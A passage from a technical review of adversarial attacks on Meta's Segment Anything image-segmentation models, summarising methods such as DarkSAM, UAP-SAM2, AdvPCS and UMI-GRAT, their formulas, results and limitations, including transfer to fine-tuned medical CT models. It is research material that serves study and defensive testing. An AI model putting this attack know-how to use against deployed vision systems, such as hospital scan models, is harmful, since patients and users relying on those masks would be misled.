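Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few hand-picked images to Meta's public SAM demo. On some clicks SAM failed to find the object, as intended, but other clicks inside the same rectangle still worked. They concluded that the service was more robust than the models they ran on their own computers, perhaps because it processed the images first. They could not do a proper count through the web interface, so the trial shows only that such an attack can sometimes work on a live service.

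### Ignoring the prompt

Attacking a grid of clicks covers only one region and one kind of prompt. A simpler attack is possible because SAM's image encoder runs before the prompt arrives. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (Croce and Hein, 2023) alters the image to push its feature embedding as far as possible from the original, ignoring prompts and masks. The same altered image then works against clicks, boxes and any other prompt.

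They tested the largest SAM on 589 objects in 100 images from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, with one click per object. They measured mIoU against human-drawn masks:

| | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate change for each image | 59.86 | 16.71 | 11.63 | 9.42 | 7.33 |
| One pattern for all images | 59.86 | 58.98 | 45.09 | 20.08 | 11.24 |

The mIoU fell by more than 70% even with a budget of ε = 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

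Croce and Hein prompted SAM with up to four clicks on the object and four off it, but in most of their examples the extra clicks did not bring the mask back. The attack worked less well on large objects than on small ones. It could not completely erase the mask when the prompt was a box around the whole image.

### One pattern for any image

With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't need to see the image in advance either. Someone who can alter files on their way to the model, but has no time to run an attack on each one, could add the same pattern to all of them. Croce and Hein computed their pattern from 100 images and tested it on others. A universal perturbation needs a larger ε because one pattern has to disturb many different images. At ε = 1 it had almost no effect, but at ε = 8 it was nearly as harmful as a perturbation computed separately for each image.

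Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, found that the conventional way of attacking single images fails when one pattern has to work on every image. Their method instead focuses on the pattern itself, training it so that its features in the encoder stay similar when it is slightly altered and differ from those of real images.

*DarkSAM* (2024), by Zhou, Song and colleagues, reports the strongest universal attack on the first SAM. For each of 100 training images, the attack merges SAM's masks for ten random prompts into a rough map of the objects. It then adjusts the pattern to push SAM's scores below zero on the objects and above zero on the background. It also changes the image's fine texture while keeping its coarse shapes, because earlier research had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

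With ε = 10, a pattern computed from ADE20K images lowered SAM's mIoU on other ADE20K images from 65.39 to 0.43 when the prompts were single clicks. The images used to compute the pattern need not resemble the images attacked. A pattern computed from SA-1B, SAM's own training set, lowered the same score to 0.24. The least effective pattern, computed from the street scenes in Cityscapes, still lowered it to 10.54. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also turned Attack-SAM into a universal attack, which lowered SAM's ADE20K score by only 2.91 points.

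DarkSAM calls its attack "prompt-free", but the kind of prompt does affect the result. A box gives SAM more information about the object than a click does, and the attack damaged the masks somewhat less when the prompts were boxes. Patterns computed with clicks lowered the mIoU for boxes on ADE20K by 28.87 points on average, while patterns computed with boxes lowered the mIoU for clicks by 57.19 points. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of prompt the user will choose would therefore do better to compute the pattern with boxes.

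### Why SAM 2 was harder to attack

The same group, Zhou, Hu and colleagues, tested DarkSAM and four other attacks on SAM 2 in *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025). On two video datasets, they found that DarkSAM removed 98.25% of the first SAM's performance but only 22.26% of SAM 2's.

They trace the difference to the first frame's prompt and the memory bank, both of which guide SAM 2 on every later frame. When they attacked one frame in the middle of a video, the clean frames before it still guided SAM 2 to the object. When they attacked the earlier frames, damaging the features in the memory bank, the mask on the current frame became noticeably worse.

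Memory can't fully explain SAM 2's resistance, because the memory is empty on a single image and DarkSAM still did little damage there. On still frames from YouTube videos, the smallest SAM 2 kept an mIoU of 64.38 under attack, while SAM 2's average without an attack was a little over 76 across the test sets. SAM 2 has a different encoder from the first SAM and more varied training data, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that both may help.

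Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, adds one pattern to every frame. To avoid depending on a particular prompt, it divides each training frame into 256 regions and puts a random prompt in each. It then pursues three aims at once:

- It makes the object's pixels look like background to SAM 2, much as DarkSAM does.
- It moves each frame's features away from those of the clean frame and towards those of unrelated videos.
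- It makes the features of neighbouring frames differ from each other, so that the memory bank no longer matches what the model is looking at.

With E for the image encoder, xₜ for the frame at time t and δ for the pattern, the memory part is:

make the similarity of E(xₜ₊₁ + δ) and E(xₜ + δ) as low as possible

As the video goes on, the frames' features drift further from one another and from the first frame, where the user gave the prompt.

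UAP-SAM2 works better than the older attacks but does not completely destroy the masks. With ε = 10 and single clicks, it reduced the average mIoU over three video datasets to 37.72 for the smallest SAM 2 and to 49.00 for the same size of SAM 2.1, a later checkpoint. These are white-box results, so even an attacker with the exact weights cut the score by only half or a little less.

### SAM 3 and its confidence scores

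SAM 3's text prompts give an attacker a new target. The detector keeps a candidate mask only if the product of the candidate's score and the presence score is high enough, so an attack can remove a mask by lowering either score, without distorting the mask's outline.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues published AdvPCS, an attack on these scores, in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026). They again compute one pattern with ε = 10, and they intend it to work for clicks, boxes and phrases.

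The attack begins by looking for the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For a phrase, a language model writes several alternatives with a similar meaning. For a click, the attack tries points on the left, in the centre and on the right of the object. For a box, it tries the normal size and versions 15% and 30% larger. In each case it keeps the prompt that makes the detector most confident, and adjusts the pattern to defeat that one:

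choose δ to minimize [ the highest score that any prompt p achieves on x + δ ]

A pattern that defeats the best prompt should also defeat weaker ones.

Next, the attack pushes both the presence score and the candidates' scores towards 0.01. If both reach it, the final score is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and SAM 3 discards the object. Boxes proved the hardest to attack, so the candidates' scores for boxes count five times as much in the calculation as those for clicks or phrases. Another term keeps the pattern similarly effective against all three kinds of prompt.

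The last part deals with the video memory. Write mₜ for the memory features at time t in the clean video and m′ₜ for those in the attacked one. The attack makes these two changes point in different directions:

mₜ − mₜ₋₁ and m′ₜ − m′ₜ₋₁

UAP-SAM2 compares attacked frames only with each other, while AdvPCS compares them with how the memory would have developed without an attack and increases the difference with each frame. AdvPCS does the same with object pointers, short vectors that the tracker uses to recognize an object from frame to frame.

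Zhou and colleagues tested SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, a smaller model derived from the SAM family. The table gives the mIoU before and after the attack on video:

| Model | Phrases, SA-Co data | Boxes, YouTube data |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 68.48 → 0.00 | 88.28 → 39.62 |
| SAM 3.1 | 68.73 → 1.32 | 87.86 → 52.93 |
| EfficientSAM3 | 73.52 → 12.50 | 57.51 → 19.25 |
| Average | 70.24 → 4.61 | 77.88 → 37.27 |

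The two columns of scores differ in their data as well as their prompts. Zhou and colleagues computed all the patterns on SA-Co, the dataset family that Meta built for SAM 3, and not on the kind of YouTube videos used in the test. Comparing clicks and boxes on the same YouTube videos better isolates the effect of the prompt. With single clicks on those videos, SAM 3's score fell from 85.29 to 6.29, so the box does seem to protect the mask.

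But the box prompt helped only in video. On still frames from YouTube, the attack lowered SAM 3's score with boxes from 88.19 to 4.18. Perhaps a good box on the first frame helps the tracker keep following the object, though Zhou and colleagues don't test this. Extra clicks help less. Over three video datasets, SAM 3's average score under attack rose from 7.45 with one click to 19.71 with five, compared with 83.35 with five clicks and no attack.

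### Which of the SAM 3 results are transferred

The AdvPCS scores appear to be white-box, with a separate pattern for each of the three models. Zhou and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but they report attacks from one model to another separately, in a chart, and call that transfer "notable". The YouTube scores show transfer in a weaker sense, since they applied the pattern to new data but apparently not to new weights.

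*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows a clear case of transfer between models. Wang, Zhang and Yang computed one pattern on SAM 3 from 100 images, with ε = 8, and tested it with text prompts on five image datasets. Their main measure was mask AP (average precision), which is higher when a model finds the right objects, outlines them well and ranks its confident answers first. It runs from 0 to 100 but is not comparable with mIoU. The pattern lowered SAM 3's mask AP from 59.43 to 18.73. When they added the same pattern to images for SAM 3.1, without using that model's weights, its score fell from 45.75 to 13.66. Each model lost roughly 70% of its clean score, so upgrading from SAM 3 to SAM 3.1 would have given a user no protection from a pattern already made for SAM 3.

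The presence score was a poor target on its own. When it was the only confidence score Wang and colleagues attacked, SAM 3 kept a mask AP of 57.34. Attacking only the candidates' scores lowered this to 37.45, and attacking the product of the two gave the 18.73. They also attacked the encoder's features by adapting the gradient method of Xia and colleagues, designed for the first SAM and models built from it. This did nearly as well, at 21.76. Damage to the shared image features can therefore still cause most of the loss in mask AP, despite the new parts in SAM 3.

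The effort put into an attack also greatly affects how well it works. In the AdvPCS tests, UAP-SAM2 lowered SAM 3's mIoU for phrases on SA-Co video to 1.18, almost as low as AdvPCS did. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average mask AP only from 59.43 to 56.82. Zhou and colleagues ran it on 1,500 frames for 15 passes with ε = 10, while Wang and colleagues used 100 images, one pass and ε = 8. The test data and measures differ too, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. Still, one failed attack is not enough to conclude that the model is robust. Wang and colleagues' own attack barely worked at ε = 4, where it left a mask AP of 56.73.

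They also tested stopping the attack partway through a video. After one attacked frame, SAM 3's mask AP on the next fourteen clean frames was 4.00 points lower than normal. After fourteen attacked frames, its mask AP on the clean fifteenth frame was 43.58 instead of 53.94, a drop of 10.36 points. SAM 3's memory carries some of the damage forward, but most of its performance returns as soon as the frames are clean.

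### Telling an attack from bad weather

SAM also fails without an attack. *GaRA-SAM* (2025), a paper on making SAM more robust, reports that SAM's performance drops considerably with noise, blur, low light and bad weather. To judge whether an attack caused a bad mask, someone needs to know how much these conditions normally affect SAM's masks.

Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, compared the first SAM's masks on dashboard photographs of city streets with its masks on copies that image-generating networks had altered to show different weather or lighting. The mean IoU between the two sets of masks was 0.87 with snow, 0.80 on wet roads and 0.70 at night. Raindrops on the windscreen did more harm, and night and raindrops together lowered the score to 0.39. Jankowski and colleagues link the greater harm from raindrops to SAM's reliance on texture,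 since raindrops change the texture of the image while night mostly changes its colours. Some of the decline in IoU may come from the image generator, which can alter the objects as well as the weather.

*ActiveSAM* (2026) presents a method that labels whole scenes using SAM 3's unchanged weights. On one standard dataset, the strongest level of motion blur lowered the method's mIoU from 56.6 to 42.5.

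The effect of occlusion, where one object hides another, is harder to separate from other things that make a video difficult. The MOSE video dataset focuses on crowded scenes in which objects disappear and return. Without an attack, SAM 3's one-click mIoU in the AdvPCS tests was 69.12 on MOSE and 85.29 on the YouTube videos.

| Cause | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | First SAM | 100 | 87 |
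| Night, with drops on the windscreen | First SAM | 100 | 39 |
| Strongest motion blur | ActiveSAM, using SAM 3 | 56.6 | 42.5 |
| Deliberate change to one image, ε = 1 | First SAM | 59.86 | 16.71 |
| Universal pattern, ε = 10, text prompts | SAM 3 | 68.48 | 0.00 |

The tests used different images and prompts, and the weather scores compare SAM with itself, so only large differences in the table are meaningful. The worst weather can do as much harm as a weak attack, but a person can see rain or blur and can't see a change of ε = 1.

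A wrong mask on a photograph taken through a wet windscreen is therefore probably an ordinary error. An attack is more plausible if a sharp daylight photograph of common objects gives empty masks wherever the user clicks, though not certain, because SAM also has trouble with camouflaged objects and intricate shapes.

Tests with bad weather or blur, like tests with random noise, can't replace tests with attacks. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) describes a benchmark for satellite and aerial images that degrades only the picture and keeps the labels fixed, so it is a good measure of accidental failure but not of resistance to attack.

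Jankowski and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the first SAM. For the attacks, they used text prompts, which they added with a separate detector. Their FIGA method changes only the pixels that most influence the mask, so the attacker can trade speed against how much of the image changes. White-box attacks worked, but SAM resisted the two black-box methods they tried. That resistance does little to protect users of the released model, because its public weights let attackers use white-box methods.

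## How an attack computed on public SAM reaches adapted models

An attacker who downloads SAM has an exact copy of the model that some people run, but only an approximation of any model adapted from it. Fine-tuning changes part of the network, so an image that ruins the public model's features may do much less damage to the adapted model's. Xia and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) worked out why attacks weaken when they transfer and built an attack, UMI-GRAT, that weakens much less.

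### What the attacker has to solve

The attacker holds an image x and the public SAM. They don't know the adapted model's task, its training data or its weights. Write M′ for the adapted model and L′ for whatever measures error in its task. The attacker wants to solve this problem:

choose δ within the budget ε to make L′( M′(x), M′(x + δ) ) as large as possible

The formula compares the model's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one, so the attacker doesn't need a correct mask. But the attacker can't compute it, because M′ and L′ are private.

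Xia and colleagues therefore replace the problem with an easier one, which is to move the features of the adapted image encoder, E′:

make ‖E′(x + δ) − E′(x)‖ as large as possible

The attacker doesn't have E′ either, so they compute δ on the public encoder E. The theory behind UMI-GRAT covers only how E′ differs from E, so experiments are needed to determine whether the new decoder depends on the damaged features.

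### Why the public gradient can point the wrong way

Think of the public encoder as a chain of m modules. Module i takes the previous module's output and returns its own:

yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Here y₀ is the image and yₘ is the feature embedding. In the adapted encoder, each module also has a term hᵢ for whatever fine-tuning added:

yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) + hᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

For a single layer with LoRA, f is multiplication by the original matrix W and h is multiplication by the correction BA. The attacker knows W but not BA.

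To find out how a pixel affects the embedding, the attacker uses the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of all the modules. Write Fᵢ and Hᵢ for the derivatives of fᵢ and hᵢ, and v for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. The two gradients are:

public: v · Fₘ ⋯ F₂ F₁

adapted: v · (Fₘ + Hₘ) ⋯ (F₂ + H₂)(F₁ + H₁)

With only two modules, multiplying out the brackets and subtracting the public gradient leaves

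difference = v · ( F₂H₁ + H₂F₁ + H₂H₁ )

The attacker can't calculate any of these terms, because each contains at least one H. A chain of m modules has 2ᵐ − 1 such terms, or 4,095 for twelve modules. A change in an early module also passes through every later module, and each can enlarge or shrink it. If the developer left the encoder unchanged, every H is zero and the two gradients are identical.

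This is the paper's main theoretical result, but it is narrower than Xia and colleagues suggest. They call the deviation "great", but the formula only shows what the difference consists of and puts no lower limit on its size. It also evaluates both products at the adapted model's intermediate features. A real attacker would use the public model's features, which differ slightly from the start, and the formula leaves out the error this adds.

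### One pixel that moves the wrong way

Because the gradient-sign method uses only a gradient's direction, a wrong direction costs the attacker more than a wrong size.

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, and the encoder has two modules whose derivatives for this pixel are single numbers, F₁ = 0.5 and F₂ = 2. With v = 1, the public gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1. It is positive, so the attack raises the red value to 130, the limit for ε = 10.

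Suppose instead that fine-tuning changed only the first module, with H₁ = −0.7. The adapted gradient is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.4. Raising the pixel value by 10, the maximum change allowed, weakens the attack by reducing the feature distance by about 4. Lowering the value to 110 would have increased the distance by about 4.

One such pixel is harmless to the attacker, but many are not. Let S be the sum of the sizes of all the adapted model's gradients, and let q be the share of S that belongs to pixels with the wrong sign. To a first approximation, the attack's total effect is

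ε × S × (1 − 2q)

If q is 0, the attack works as well as a white-box one. If q is 0.25, a quarter of the total has the wrong sign and the attack loses half its effect. If q is 0.5, the gains and losses cancel, and the attacker's change has about as much effect as random noise.

Xia and colleagues looked for this loss of direction on CT images. They computed white-box attacks on public SAM and on a medical model adapted from it, then compared the resulting changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The changes from two older attack methods agreed less than those from the new method.

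### A starting pattern learned in advance

UMI-GRAT has two parts. The first, universal meta-initialization (UMI), is a pattern that every attack starts from. Any attack on feature distance needs a starting change, because at the clean image the distance is zero and the gradient gives no useful direction.

The idea is that some weaknesses belong to the encoder itself and not to any particular image, and that these are the ones most likely to survive fine-tuning. To find them, Xia and colleagues used the largest of the first SAM's encoders and 20,000 ordinary images, half from SA-1B and half from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The procedure runs for seven rounds. In each round it makes two copies of the current pattern and updates both, image by image:

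- The first copy takes five gradient-sign steps that push the current image's features as far from their clean position as possible. This favours patterns that a few more steps can quickly turn into a strong attack.
- The second copy receives the smallest addition that pushes the current image's features past a set distance. This favours patterns that already work on most images.

The procedure then moves the pattern towards the two copies. The update rule comes from Reptile, an algorithm for learning good starting points:

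new pattern = δ + η × ½ × [ (δ₁ − δ) + (δ₂ − δ) ]

With the paper's setting of η = 1, the new pattern is the average of the two copies, δ₁ and δ₂. If one copy adds 4 to a pixel and the other adds 8, the new pattern adds 6.

The attacker does all this before choosing a target. Once the attacker has a target image, one more step adjusts the pattern to it, changing each value by up to 4 in the direction that brings the image's average features closer to those of natural photographs. A CT slice looks very different from the photographs on which Meta trained SAM, and the adjustment is meant to bring it into a range where the public encoder's gradients are more informative. The total change must stay within the budget of 10, so a pixel with +7 from the pattern and +4 from the adjustment ends up at +10.

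### Noise in place of the unknown fine-tuning

The second part, the gradient robust attack (GRAT), deals with the missing H terms. The attacker can't know them, so the method adds random noise and looks for image changes that work despite it.

After each module, the altered image's features differ from the clean image's by some amount, dᵢ. An ordinary attack on the encoder maximizes only the last difference, dₘ. GRAT maximizes

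‖ dₘ + (1 / (m − 1)) × ( ξ₁d₁ + ξ₂d₂ + … + ξₘ₋₁dₘ₋₁ ) ‖

where each ξᵢ is random noise from a normal distribution. The attack draws the noise once per step.

For example, suppose two pixels have gradients of +2 and +0.1 through dₘ, and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.5. The first gradient stays positive at every step, so its pixel moves steadily up, while the second changes sign from one step to the next, so its pixel moves back and forth. The attack therefore relies on pixels whose gradient sign the noise rarely flips, and these are also more likely to have the right direction in a fine-tuned model.

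Xia and colleagues present this loss as following from their formula, but it follows only loosely. They multiply every module's gradient by noise, drop the terms where noise multiplies noise, and then simplify what remains into the sum above. That last step is a design choice, not a consequence of the algebra. Real fine-tuning also moves the weights in whatever direction helps the new task, rather than at random. The case for the noise loss therefore has to rest on how well it works.

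### The adapted models

Xia and colleagues attacked models that other researchers had already made from the first SAM.

The medical model is SAMed, from *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2023), which outlines eight abdominal organs. Zhang and Liu started from the smallest SAM, froze the encoder's original weights and added LoRA matrices of rank 4 to the query and value projections in every encoder block. These projections help determine which parts of the image influence each other. Zhang and Liu also trained the mask decoder. The trained parts amount to 5.25% of the original model's size.

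Zhang and Liu got a Dice score of 67.95 (out of 100) when they trained only the decoder, and 81.88 with the small LoRA matrices added to the encoder. The medical model is therefore a fair test of whether an attack survives a useful change to the encoder.

The dataset consists of 3,779 single slices from 30 CT scans, as Zhang and Liu explain, and 12 of those scans are for testing. Xia and colleagues describe the slices as 3,779 separate CT scans.

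The shadow and camouflage models come from *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). One marks shadows in photographs, and the other finds animals and other objects that blend into their surroundings. Both freeze the encoder of the largest SAM and add adapters that give each layer extra information about the image, including its fine detail.

Chen and colleagues started their decoder from Meta's weights and tuned it, so their adapted models have more in common with public SAM than just the encoder. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, say that developers usually train the decoder from scratch.

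None of the models takes a prompt. The developers built them to find organs, shadows or hidden animals from the image alone. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess where a user will click, and the user can't recover a lost mask by clicking again.

### Results on scans, shadows and camouflage

Every attack used ε = 10 and ran for ten steps of size 2. The baseline is MI-FGSM, a gradient-sign method with momentum, so each step follows a running total of the gradients so far. The other four are more elaborate attempts to improve transfer. DMI-FGSM and BSR alter the image at each step, BSR by shuffling and rotating blocks of it. PGN looks for changes that still work when slightly modified, and ILPD targets features in the middle of the network.

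Xia and colleagues call their method UMI-GRAT in the text and MUI-GRAT in the tables, but the two names refer to the same thing.

| Attack | CT scans: Dice | Shadows: error | COD10K: structure | CAMO: structure | CHAMELEON: structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 4.39 | 0.435 | 0.395 | 0.416 |
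| PGN | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.368 | 0.336 | 0.340 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.402 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 0.332 |

The last three columns show results on camouflage datasets, and "structure" means the S-measure. A successful attack lowers the Dice and structure scores and raises the shadow error.

On CT scans, UMI-GRAT reduced the model's performance to almost nothing, while BSR, the best earlier method, reduced it to about a third of its original level. The Hausdorff distance, which increases as the predicted outlines get farther from the correct ones, rose from 20.64 to 111.87.

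The shadow result needs more care. The score is BER, which Xia and colleagues expand as "bit error rate". Chen and colleagues, who built the model, use the abbreviation for balance error rate, and *Multi-scale Contrastive Adaptor Learning for Segmenting Anything in Underperformed Scenes* (2024) gives a formula for the same dataset that amounts to this:

BER = ½ × ( share of shadow pixels missed + share of other pixels wrongly marked as shadow )

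The tables report it multiplied by 100. A model that marks nothing misses every shadow pixel but makes no other mistakes, so it scores 50. An error of 12.46 is nearly nine times the normal error. It could mean that the model misses 20% of the shadow and wrongly marks about 5% of everything else, but the mask would still be recognizable. Before adaptation, SAM scored 40.51 in Chen and colleagues' test, so even under attack the shadow model did much better than the public model it came from.

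On camouflaged objects, the new method, UMI-GRAT, did little more damage than plain MI-FGSM. UMI-GRAT lowered the structure score on COD10K by 0.523, and MI-FGSM lowered it by 0.511, or 98% as much. On CAMO and CHAMELEON, two other camouflage datasets, ILPD lowered the score slightly more than UMI-GRAT did. UMI-GRAT had a larger advantage on other tasks, where MI-FGSM did only 54% as much damage on CT scans and 26% as much on shadows.

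The attacked camouflage model also seems to mark a good deal of background as animal, in addition to missing the real animals. Its mean error per pixel on COD10K, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.025 to 0.248. An empty mask has an error equal to the animal's share of the picture, so missing the animals could explain the increase by itself only if they filled about a quarter of the average picture.

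### Why the simple attack works on some tasks and not others

Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to how close each task is to what SAM already did. Finding a camouflaged animal still means outlining an object in a photograph, so fine-tuning may have left most gradient signs unchanged, whereas segmenting CT scans or shadows requires the model to learn something new.

They checked this by measuring how far each attack moved the features in the public encoder and in the adapted one. On camouflage, MI-FGSM moved both by nearly the same amount. On CT scans and shadows, it moved the public features much farther than the adapted ones. UMI-GRAT moved the adapted features only slightly less than the public ones on every task.

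Chen and colleagues used the same encoder and the same kind of adapter for shadows and camouflage, so the type of adaptation can't account for the gap between them. The amount of training might, since they trained the shadow model for 90 passes through its data and the camouflage model for 20. More training could have moved the adapters further from their starting point, whatever the task. Comparing checkpoints of one model from different stages of training would help show whether the task or the amount of training explains the gap, but Xia and colleagues didn't do this.

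The complexity of UMI-GRAT does little to protect a developer whose adapted model still outlines objects in ordinary photographs, because an attacker could do almost the same damage with a method from 2018.

### Which part does the work

Xia and colleagues also tested the starting pattern and the noise loss separately, each added to MI-FGSM:

| Attack | CT scans: Dice | Shadows: error | COD10K: structure |
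|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| + starting pattern | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| + noise loss | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| + both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

On CT scans, the noise loss alone provides 97% of the improvement over MI-FGSM. The pattern learned from 20,000 images lowers the Dice score by about 3 points on its own, but by only about 1 point when added to the noise loss. Qin and colleagues, who developed a competing attack, criticize methods of this kind for needing so much of SAM's original data, but an attacker targeting medical models could skip learning the pattern and lose very little.

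The pattern matters more on shadows, where it adds 0.41 to the error by itself and the noise loss adds 3.76 by itself, but the two together add 8.15. On camouflage, the pattern accounts for most of the improvement, but the total is only about 0.01.

The same test with PGN as the basic attack gave mixed results. On shadows, PGN alone produced an error of 5.16, which rose to 6.46 with the pattern, 10.36 with the noise loss and 33.98 with both. The last figure is close to SAM's error on shadows without any adaptation, so the shadow model can fail badly under an attack of the same strength. On CT scans, however, PGN with both additions left a Dice score of 9.62, making it a weaker attack than UMI-GRAT alone.

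Xia and colleagues recommend adding UMI-GRAT to any existing attack, but not every combination improves on UMI-GRAT alone. Adding the image changes from DMI-FGSM weakened the attack on shadow detection, reducing the error it caused from 12.46 to 5.48. An attacker who knows nothing about the task and can't query the model can't tell which version will work best. The highest score in each column therefore overstates what such an attacker should expect. A single method's row across all the tasks is a better guide.

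### Repeat runs and a second team

The scores in the main results have no error bars. Xia and colleagues say in the paper's checklist that these would have taken too much computation. They did repeat the attacks five times on a subset of the images, with different random numbers each time, and the gaps between MI-FGSM and UMI-GRAT were too large to be explained by the random numbers. The CT Dice score averaged 31.35 under MI-FGSM (standard deviation 1.11) and 2.01 under UMI-GRAT (standard deviation 0.28). The shadow errors were 3.05 and 10.10, respectively, and varied by less than 0.3.

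The choice of images has a bigger effect. Under MI-FGSM, the Dice score was 40.83 on the full test set and 31.35 on the subset, a gap more than eight times the variation between runs. The full test set contains scans from only 12 patients, so scans from a different hospital could shift the result noticeably, though probably not enough to make a model usable if its score has fallen to 5.

Qin and colleagues later ran UMI-GRAT as a comparison for their own attack, VeSCA. They measured a shadow error of 11.96, close to the original 12.46, though their clean score and their result for the basic momentum attack were both somewhat lower than in the original work. The agreement is more convincing because they were promoting a rival method and had no reason to make UMI-GRAT look good.

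Qin and colleagues also tested UMI-GRAT on two kinds of target that Xia and colleagues had not. On the model adapted to map roads, it cut recall from 67.9% to 23.0%. Qin and colleagues list full fine-tuning of the encoder among the adaptations they covered, and by elimination the road model appears to be the example. If so, this suggests the attack can still work after an adaptation that allows every weight to change. The other target, Grounded SAM, uses SAM's encoder as Meta released it and adds a separate detector that reads text. UMI-GRAT lowered its average precision from 51.3 to 32.8, a smaller relative loss, perhaps because the detector doesn't depend on SAM's features.

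### What the attack costs

UMI-GRAT takes 0.36 seconds per image, compared with 2.91 for BSR and 3.96 for PGN. It is faster because it runs one copy of the image through the encoder at each step, while BSR and PGN run eight. Xia and colleagues limited those two methods to eight copies to save time, which may have made them look weaker than they are.

The timings are for the smallest SAM and images of 512 × 512 pixels. Each CT scan in the test dataset has 85 to 198 slices, so altering a whole scan would take about 30 to 70 seconds. The shadow and camouflage models use the largest encoder, so attacks on them would take longer to compute.

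Xia and colleagues don't say how long the preparation takes, but their settings allow a rough estimate. Seven rounds of 20,000 images, with five steps per image for the first copy alone, come to 700,000 steps. At the speed measured for the smallest SAM, that would take about seven hours. The largest encoder is slower and the second copy needs additional steps, so the preparation probably takes days on one card. The attacker only has to do this once and can then use the pattern against any number of models.

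### When the simple attack transfers better

Xia and colleagues also ran the attacks between the first SAM's three public sizes, on 500 images from SA-1B. The table gives the mIoU left after an attack computed on one size and used against another, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

| Attack computed on | Used against | MI-FGSM | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Middle | 24.12 | 9.27 |
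| Smallest | Largest | 34.96 | 15.41 |
| Middle | Smallest | 21.11 | 23.05 |
| Middle | Largest | 25.10 | 28.67 |
| Largest | Smallest | 29.35 | 25.26 |
| Largest | Middle | 24.71 | 18.12 |

With the middle size (ViT-L) as the surrogate, UMI-GRAT did worse than the simple attack against both other sizes. Xia and colleagues mention this but don't explain it. They learned the starting pattern on the largest encoder, but its mismatch with ViT-L isn't enough to explain the result, because the smallest encoder has the same mismatch and gave the biggest improvement as a surrogate.

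The theory doesn't help here either, because it describes an adapted model as the public model plus a change to each module, and the three sizes are separate networks with different numbers of layers. UMI-GRAT's success between some of them suggests that the noise loss makes attacks transfer better in general rather than specifically imitating fine-tuning. UMI-GRAT fails with the middle size, however, so the benefit is not guaranteed.

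Xia and colleagues don't specify which size of SAM they used against each adapted model. They may have matched the sizes, at least for the medical model, since the timing test used the smallest SAM. If so, their results assume that the attacker knows or guesses the right checkpoint.

### What the experiment doesn't settle

The main results don't include a white-box attack on the adapted models, which would show how much damage is possible at ε = 10 and therefore how much of that damage an attacker can do with the public weights alone. This omission hardly matters for CT scans, where the Dice score of 5.22 is already near the bottom of the scale. For shadows, it leaves unclear whether the error of 12.46 means that the attack transferred badly or that the model is fairly robust. Combining the attack with PGN raises the error to 33.98, which suggests that the original attack transferred badly.

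The table also has no row for random noise. A CT slice has large smooth areas, and a model trained on clean slices might lose some accuracy with any change of ε = 10. The size of the change can't explain all of the damage, since MI-FGSM and UMI-GRAT had the same budget and UMI-GRAT lowered the Dice score by 36 points more. But it is unclear how much of MI-FGSM's own damage comes from the public gradient and how much from disturbing the image at all. Running the model once on images with random noise would have shown this and taken very little compute.

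The attack also needs the image in advance, so an intruder in a hospital would have to run it on each scan before passing the scan on. The starting pattern is the same for every image, but Xia and colleagues report it only as the first stage of a ten-step attack. They don't give scores for adding only the pattern to a scan, which is what an intruder without time or a graphics card would want to do.

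The medical test may also give the attacker more control than a real attacker would have. According to Zhang and Liu, the model receives slices of 224 × 224 pixels and enlarges them to 512 × 512. The timing test used 512 × 512 images, which suggests that the attack altered the slices after they were enlarged, just before the encoder. If an attacker could edit only the stored scan, their changes would be resized along with it, which could blur some of them away.

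The attack never uses the adapted weights, but Xia and colleagues don't explain how they chose the strength of the noise, the size of the first adjustment and the number of rounds. If they picked the values that worked best on these medical, shadow and camouflage models, they had feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have. The rerun on the road model eases this concern somewhat, because that model wasn't among the ones they attacked.

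All the adapted models in both studies come from the first SAM. Wang and colleagues successfully transferred an attack from SAM 3 to SAM 3.1, but both are Meta's own releases rather than private adaptations. A developer who adapts SAM 3 today can't infer their own risk from the scores for SAMed.

Xia and colleagues attacked only unprotected models, and they list the lack of a tested defence among the paper's limitations. They didn't try recompressing the images, smoothing them or training the adapted models on attacked examples, so the Dice score of 5.22 was measured on a model with no defences.

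## Testing a model you have adapted

A developer can run these attacks on an adapted model before anyone else does. The developer also has the adapted weights, which an outside attacker usually lacks. Testing with them shows how much more damaging an attack would be if the weights leaked. A weak attack makes any model look safe, so the test should include the strongest attacks available.

### How VeSCA works

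UMI-GRAT produces one altered image. VeSCA, the attack by Qin and colleagues, first finds a region of altered images that damage the public encoder's features, then picks one from it at random. Public SAM and an adapted model share many weaknesses but not all, so a change that only just works on public SAM may fail on the adapted model. A change is more likely to work on both if similar changes also damage the public encoder's features.

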